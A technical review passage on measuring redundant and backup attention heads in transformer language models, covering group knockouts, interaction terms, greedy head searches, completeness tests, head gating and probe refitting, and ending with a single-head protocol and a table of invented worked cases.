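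Both results should also be measured as changes in the logit difference, divided by the same gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Under these conditions, the interaction identity implies that any difference between the graft and the knockout comes from how the head combines with the rest of the run.

The corrupted prompts should remove the deciding information without substituting an opposite answer, because mirror-image prompts force the average knockout and graft effects to be equal. The researchers should choose the heads by something other than their knockout or graft effects, such as their direct effects, since selecting by either result would favour that experiment.

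Random heads are a useful control, but more than one random set is needed. *Inherited Heads* (2026) compared five random sets of 29 heads in an audio language model, each with the same number of heads per layer as the set under study. Their accuracy on the same steering test ranged from 0.8% to 65%, so a selected set could look much better or much worse than chance depending on which random set it was compared with.

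The Name Movers in GPT-2 small would make a good first test. Researchers could pair each prompt with one that uses three unrelated names, swap the heads' activations in both directions, and record each later head's contribution. Backup heads that depend on information about "Mary" should offset part of the knockout but little of the graft. Repeating the experiment with the Negative Name Movers fixed at their original outputs in each run would show how much of any difference comes from copy suppression.

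## Measuring heads that back each other up

Researchers can't detect a backup head that writes almost nothing in the clean run by knocking out or grafting that head alone. To find it, they have to change several heads at once and compare the result with the effects of changing each one separately.

### Group knockouts

The simplest method takes two groups of heads, such as the Name Movers and their backups, and knocks out each group alone and then both together. Let $\Delta(U)$ be the fall in the logit difference after a knockout of all the heads in a set $U$. The interaction between groups $A$ and $B$ is

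$$I_{AB} = \Delta(A \cup B) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B)$$

This is the interaction between two components from the comparison of knockouts and grafts, with its sign reversed. It is positive when each group can stand in for the other, because knocking out both together then does more damage than the sum of the damage from knocking out each alone.

*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) measured these interactions in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. The groups of heads were the three Name Movers, the eight Backup Name Movers and the two Negative Name Movers. The main experiment tested 21 combinations of heads on 128 pairs of names and eight kinds of prompt, made from four sentence frames with the names in either order. Erramilli replaced each head's output with its average over clean prompts from the same template, then repeated the experiment with zeros instead.

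On the original template, mean replacement gave these results:

| Heads knocked out | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Name Movers | 0.463 |
| Backup Name Movers | 0.350 |
| Both groups, if the losses simply added | 0.813 |
| Both groups, as measured | 1.869 |

The interaction is about 1.06, so the joint knockout did more than twice the predicted damage. Knocking out the Name Movers does 0.463 of damage while the backups are in place and 1.519 once they are gone (1.869 − 0.350, calculated here). Restoring the Name Movers in a run that lacks both groups would recover the same 1.519. Knocking out the Name Movers alone therefore reveals less than a third of what they can contribute without backups.

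Erramilli gives an example of how this could change a prediction, assuming that the right name leads by 1.5 in the clean run. Adding the separate losses predicts a lead of 0.687 after both knockouts, but subtracting the measured loss gives −0.369, which puts the wrong name ahead. With the average clean-run lead of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, the right name would still be ahead by about 1.7 after both knockouts.

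The Negative Name Movers interact with the Name Movers even more strongly. The next table averages over all eight kinds of prompt, and a negative fall means the logit difference rose. The zero-replacement figure for the Name Movers alone was calculated for this report from the other three figures in its column.

| Heads knocked out | Mean replacement | Zero replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Name Movers | 0.304 | −0.115 |
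| Negative Name Movers | −2.270 | −2.335 |
| Both groups | −0.136 | −0.769 |
| Interaction | 1.830 | 1.681 |

Knocking out the Negative Name Movers alone raises the logit difference by 2.27, because they no longer suppress "Mary". Knocking out both groups raises it by only 0.136, because without the Name Movers there is much less of a prediction to suppress. Losing the Name Movers lowers the logit difference by 0.304 when copy suppression can respond to their loss and by 2.134 (calculated here) when it can't, seven times as much.

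Both interactions are positive, but only the first comes from backup heads, so we can't identify the mechanism from the sign alone. Knocking out the second group by itself helps separate the two cases, because removing backup heads lowers the score or leaves it unchanged, while removing suppressing heads raises it.

The interaction with the Negative Name Movers was larger than the interaction with the backups for every kind of prompt and both replacement values. This fits the earlier evidence that copy suppression supplies a good part of the repair in GPT-2 small. Still, after Erramilli subtracted the single-group effects and the pairwise interactions, 0.319 of the joint effect of all three groups remained with mean replacement, and 0.601 remained with zeros.

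In a second experiment, Erramilli tested whether interactions between groups help predict knockouts that were not used to fit the model. The experiment used 240 combinations of heads, 256 name pairs and one template. A model that added up separate effects for the three groups had an average error of 0.386. Including an interaction between the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers cut the error to 0.259, while including one between the Name Movers and backups cut it only to 0.377. Erramilli notes that an interaction can be strong when two whole groups are removed but improve predictions little on average if few of the tested combinations come close to removing both.

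When researchers already know the groups of heads, they can test every combination of groups with few knockouts. Three groups, for example, require only seven. Without known groups, testing every pair among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would take 10,296 joint knockouts (calculated here) and could still miss a backup shared among three heads.

Researchers can reduce the number of measurements by changing many components at once in varied combinations and solving for the few effects that matter. Erramilli tested this on an artificial system with 64 components, whose response had only four nonzero terms, two of them interactions. The method found them with 64 to 72 measurements, compared with 2,016 for testing every pair. It depends on there being few interactions, which may not be true of a language model. It can also attribute an effect to the wrong component if two components always change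 together, so the result needs checking on new combinations.

Some experiments don't need interaction terms. Erramilli also shifted the activations of Qwen2.5-7B in eight layers, using one direction per layer that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts. Adding all 28 pairwise interaction terms did not detectably improve predictions of how strongly the model leaned toward refusing.

### Ranking heads after earlier knockouts

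Researchers who don't know which heads back each other up can build a group step by step. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) did this for five Qwen and Gemma models in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* Each prompt contained a website's domain name and IP address, and the model had to copy one of them.

Let $L(S)$ be the fall in the log probability of the answer's first token when the heads in set $S$ output zero. The search starts with an empty set and at each step adds the head with the largest extra loss:

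$$h_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{h \notin S}\,[\,L(S \cup \{h\}) - L(S)\,]$$

The procedure stops after adding ten heads to the set, or when the next head adds less than 5% of the loss from the first. Suppose either of two heads is enough for the answer. Each scores zero when tested alone, but once one of them is in the set, the other's score is the whole loss.

With 30 candidates and no more than ten steps, the search needs at most 255 joint knockouts (calculated here), each averaged over the test prompts. Testing every set of ten candidates would require far more.

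The search found only three to five of the 20 heads that Kadir and colleagues had chosen by testing heads one at a time. They report that the two sets were equally damaging to remove. Redundancy could explain the small overlap, but so could the selection rules. Each of the 20 heads also had to pass a test of whether it mattered more for this task than for others, and their ranking combined knockouts with grafts.

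The search considers only 30 candidates, the heads with the largest single-knockout effects out of as many as 1,152. This may exclude backups that are inactive in the clean run, which are the kind of head the search is best suited to find. Gong and colleagues avoid this restriction by ranking the heads again after removing the primary ones.

Adding one head at a time can also fail when three heads do the same job. If any one of them is enough, removing a second still doesn't increase the loss, so the search has no basis for selecting it. If removing an unrelated head had increased the loss by 1.0 at the first step, the search would stop as soon as the largest further increase fell below 0.05, before it reached the third head (worked here).

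Joint knockouts don't solve the problem of a saturated score either. For each model, Kadir and colleagues replaced the last-token outputs of a final set of one to nine heads with those from a prompt that asked for the website's category. In Gemma-4-E4B, this lowered the log probability of the right answer by 0.000. The opposite graft raised it by 3.33, while grafting random heads lowered it by 0.45.

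This may be evidence of backups outside the set, but Kadir and colleagues caution that the models were often almost certain of the answer, with a clean log probability of −0.0001 in two of the five. If the right token's logit then fell by three, its log probability would fall by only about 0.002 (calculated here). The knockout's effect would have to be measured with the logit difference to show whether other heads had compensated.

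### Comparing a circuit with the full model

Researchers can also test whether a proposed circuit leaves out any backups. The usual keep-only test, which Wang and colleagues call faithfulness, can miss them. If a model contains two identical circuits and either can do the task alone, each circuit passes the test even though it omits half of the model's mechanism.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ is intact, and $F(M)$ the same for the full model $M$. The test removes the same set of heads $K$ from both and compares the results:

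$$\text{incompleteness} = |\,F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\,|$$

This difference should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit $C$. In the example with two identical circuits, suppose $C$ contains only the first and $K$ is all of $C$. Removing $K$ leaves nothing in $C$, but the full model still answers correctly using the second circuit. The difference is therefore large, which shows that $C$ is missing the second circuit.

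A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. They tried random subsets, whole classes of heads such as the Name Movers, and subsets built one head at a time to make the incompleteness as large as possible. Their circuit did well on the first two kinds, but on the third the incompleteness reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference.

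Those subsets usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The result shows that the 26 heads are not the whole mechanism, but it doesn't identify the missing components. The circuit scored well on random subsets, so a test can easily miss redundancy if it doesn't include a search for the worst case.

Faithfulness alone does not show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without the backups or the Negative Name Movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was off by 0.46. But when they removed the same random subsets or whole classes of heads from the simpler circuit and the full model, the full model did much better, which showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

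Wang and colleagues used the same idea to check that each head belonged in the circuit. For each head $v$, they looked for a set $K$ of other heads whose removal made $v$ matter, as measured by

$$|\,F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\,|$$

For most heads, removing the rest of the head's class was enough to reveal its effect. With its partners removed, every head changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference. A head that looks useless while its partners are present can pass this test, but only if the researcher finds the right partners to remove.

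### Searching for sufficient sets of heads

Other methods search over all the heads at once. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiply each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate. They adjust the gates by gradient descent so that the model predicts the right text, and leave the model's weights unchanged. Each head adds only one number to fit, so this takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters.

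A gate near 1 is ambiguous, because the gate of a head that does nothing for the task can take any value. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates first with no push toward either value, then refit them twice from that starting point, once with a weak push toward 1 and once with a weak push toward 0. In both refits, the gate stays near 1 if the head is helpful and near 0 if it is harmful. An irrelevant head's gate moves toward 1 in the first refit and toward 0 in the second.

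If two heads can replace each other, the fit that pushes toward 0 can switch off either one. Which one it switches off may depend on the random seed, so Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten seeds. The table gives the share of heads in Llama-3.2-3B that scored at least 0.5 for helpfulness.

| Task | Helpful in all ten fits | Helpful in at least one fit |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.5% | 67.9% |
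| Common sense | 4.5% | 75.4% |
| Mathematics | 24.6% | 75.1% |

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that are each sufficient for the task and that overlap little. If so, a head is necessary if it belongs to every sufficient set and replaceable if it belongs to only some of them (worked here). Ten fits may not find all the sufficient sets, so the first column is likely to overstate how many heads are necessary.

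Some of the variation could also come from the fitting procedure, since a head that barely matters might fall on either side of 0.5. Researchers could check this by removing each of two sets with little overlap from the full model, then removing both together. If the sets are alternatives, the model should still work after losing either set but not after losing both.

Nam and colleagues also compared their scores with grafts in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In one test, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples and grafted in each head's output from the unshuffled prompt. Heads that restored the answer had much higher helpfulness scores than other heads. The comparison used each head's highest score over ten fits, so it measures whether a head belongs to any sufficient set, which a graft should also detect if redundancy doesn't hide the head.

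*K-MSHC*, a method whose name stands for minimum sufficient head circuits, makes redundancy part of the definition. Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, look for the smallest set of heads $H$ such that restoring any $K$ of them to a model that lacks $H$ brings performance back above a threshold:

$$\text{threshold} = S_{\text{base}} + \epsilon\,(S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{base}})$$

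Here $S_{\text{full}}$ is the full model's score, $S_{\text{base}}$ is a reduced model's score, and $\epsilon$ sets how much of the gap between the two scores the heads must close.

As written, any set of exactly $K$ heads meets the condition, because restoring all of them gives back the full model (worked here). The definition makes sense only if it also requires that the model does badly without $H$, which Chowdhary and colleagues list as a property of these sets.

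Their search first removes five neighbouring layers at a time to find which matter. It then draws random subsets of the heads in those layers, restores each subset, and discards the worst one if it falls below the threshold. They ran it 20 times on Gemma-9B for grammar, arithmetic and word problems, with $K = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$.

The chosen heads varied between runs, and Chowdhary and colleagues suggest that each task may have several equivalent circuits. The search may also cause some of the variation, because it tests only ten random subsets at each step.

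The threshold is also low. On arithmetic, the full model scored 0.99 and the model without its most important layers scored 0.55, so a subset passes at about 0.66 (calculated here), while guessing would score 0.5. The score comes from a classifier trained on the model's final-layer activations, not from the model's own answers, so a subset that passes preserves some information about the right answer but may not be enough for the model to give that answer.

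### Deleting one direction from a layer

Redundancy causes the same problem on a smaller scale when researchers delete a single direction from a layer's activations. They train a linear probe to read a variable from the activations, then remove the direction the probe uses. If the model's accuracy hardly changes, they may conclude that the model doesn't need the variable.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that the variable is usually still in the activations. After deleting the direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. In a small transformer that tracks how deeply brackets are nested, probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion. In a small Mamba model, which uses recurrence instead of attention, probe accuracy on another task went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of 60 trained models, probe accuracy stayed within 0.02 of its original value.

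Suppose the activations store a value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read the second. The model's accuracy doesn't change if the rest of the model uses only the second copy, but it collapses if the rest uses only the first, even though $y$ is still present. Neither result shows whether the model needs $y$.

To remove the variable more thoroughly, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection, an existing method that trains a probe, deletes its direction, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance. Deleting many directions would harm a model regardless of what they contained, so Jiang also deleted random sets of the same size. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy when the variable was removed, but less than 3% after the random deletions. A pretrained Mamba model had lost 0.02%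 on one task when Jiang deleted only the first direction.

Training one new probe takes little compute and serves the same purpose as Wang and colleagues' second round of path patching, after the Name Mover knockout. The full procedure needs many more probes, with a limit of 256 directions in the pretrained models. It also removes only what a linear probe can read, so the model could still use information stored in a more complex form.

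### A protocol for one head

A short protocol for a single head can combine these methods. It uses the logit difference throughout and corrupted prompts with three unrelated names.

1. **Direct effect.** Calculate the direct effect of replacing the head's output with its activation from the corrupted prompt.
2. **Knockout.** Make the same replacement, let later components respond, and record each one's contribution before and after.
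3. **Graft.** Copy the head's clean output into the corrupted run and measure the gain.
4. **Partners.** Pick the later components whose contributions changed most in the knockout. Add heads with a similar role in the same or earlier layers, which can't respond to the knockout but may do the same job.
5. **Group knockout.** Knock out the partners alone, then together with the head, and calculate the interaction.

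The table shows results calculated for this report from six invented cases. In the first four, the head writes 2.0 toward the right name. In the last two, it writes nothing toward either name and acts only through a later component, which writes 2.0. The table gives the direct effect as the size of the loss, so a negative value is a gain.

| Partner | Direct effect | Knockout loss | Graft gain | Loss without partner | Loss without both | Interaction |
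|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent head that writes 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Backup that replaces 70% | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Copy suppression that cancels 70% | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 | −1.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Eraser that cancels 70% in any run | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Second head that can also trigger the later component | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
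| Later head that needs this head's signal | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

If the direct effect, knockout and graft agree, as in the top row, there is no sign of compensation, so we can accept the knockout result without adjustment.

If knocking out a head lowers the score only slightly, although its direct effect and graft gain are both large, the likely cause is either a backup head or copy suppression. These three measurements and the interaction between the head and its partner are the same in both cases. Only knocking out the partner by itself distinguishes them, because removing a suppressing head raises the score.

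If the graft gain is as small as the knockout loss and both are well below the direct effect, an eraser is probably the cause. In that case, the head's net contribution is small in both runs. With mirror-image prompts, a head with a backup would also show a graft gain as small as its knockout loss, so the protocol avoids name swaps.

A head with no direct effect and no knockout loss would normally be excluded from a search. But a large graft gain is a reason to keep it, because another head may be doing the same job at the same time. The group knockout can confirm whether one is.

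In the opposite conflict, knocking out a head causes a large loss but grafting it produces no gain. This suggests that the head depends on something missing from the corrupted run, as the S-Inhibition Heads should when the corrupted prompt uses unrelated names. Repeating the graft with a name-swapped prompt would test that explanation.

Real heads can fit several rows at once. The Name Movers have both backups and suppressing heads as partners, so it is better to knock out each kind of partner separately before combining them. A silent backup would score close to zero on the first three measurements and show a loss only after the head it replaces is gone. If the group knockout also has no effect, the head may be irrelevant to the task, or the group may be missing another head that can do its job. The next test is to rank all the heads again with the known partners knocked out.
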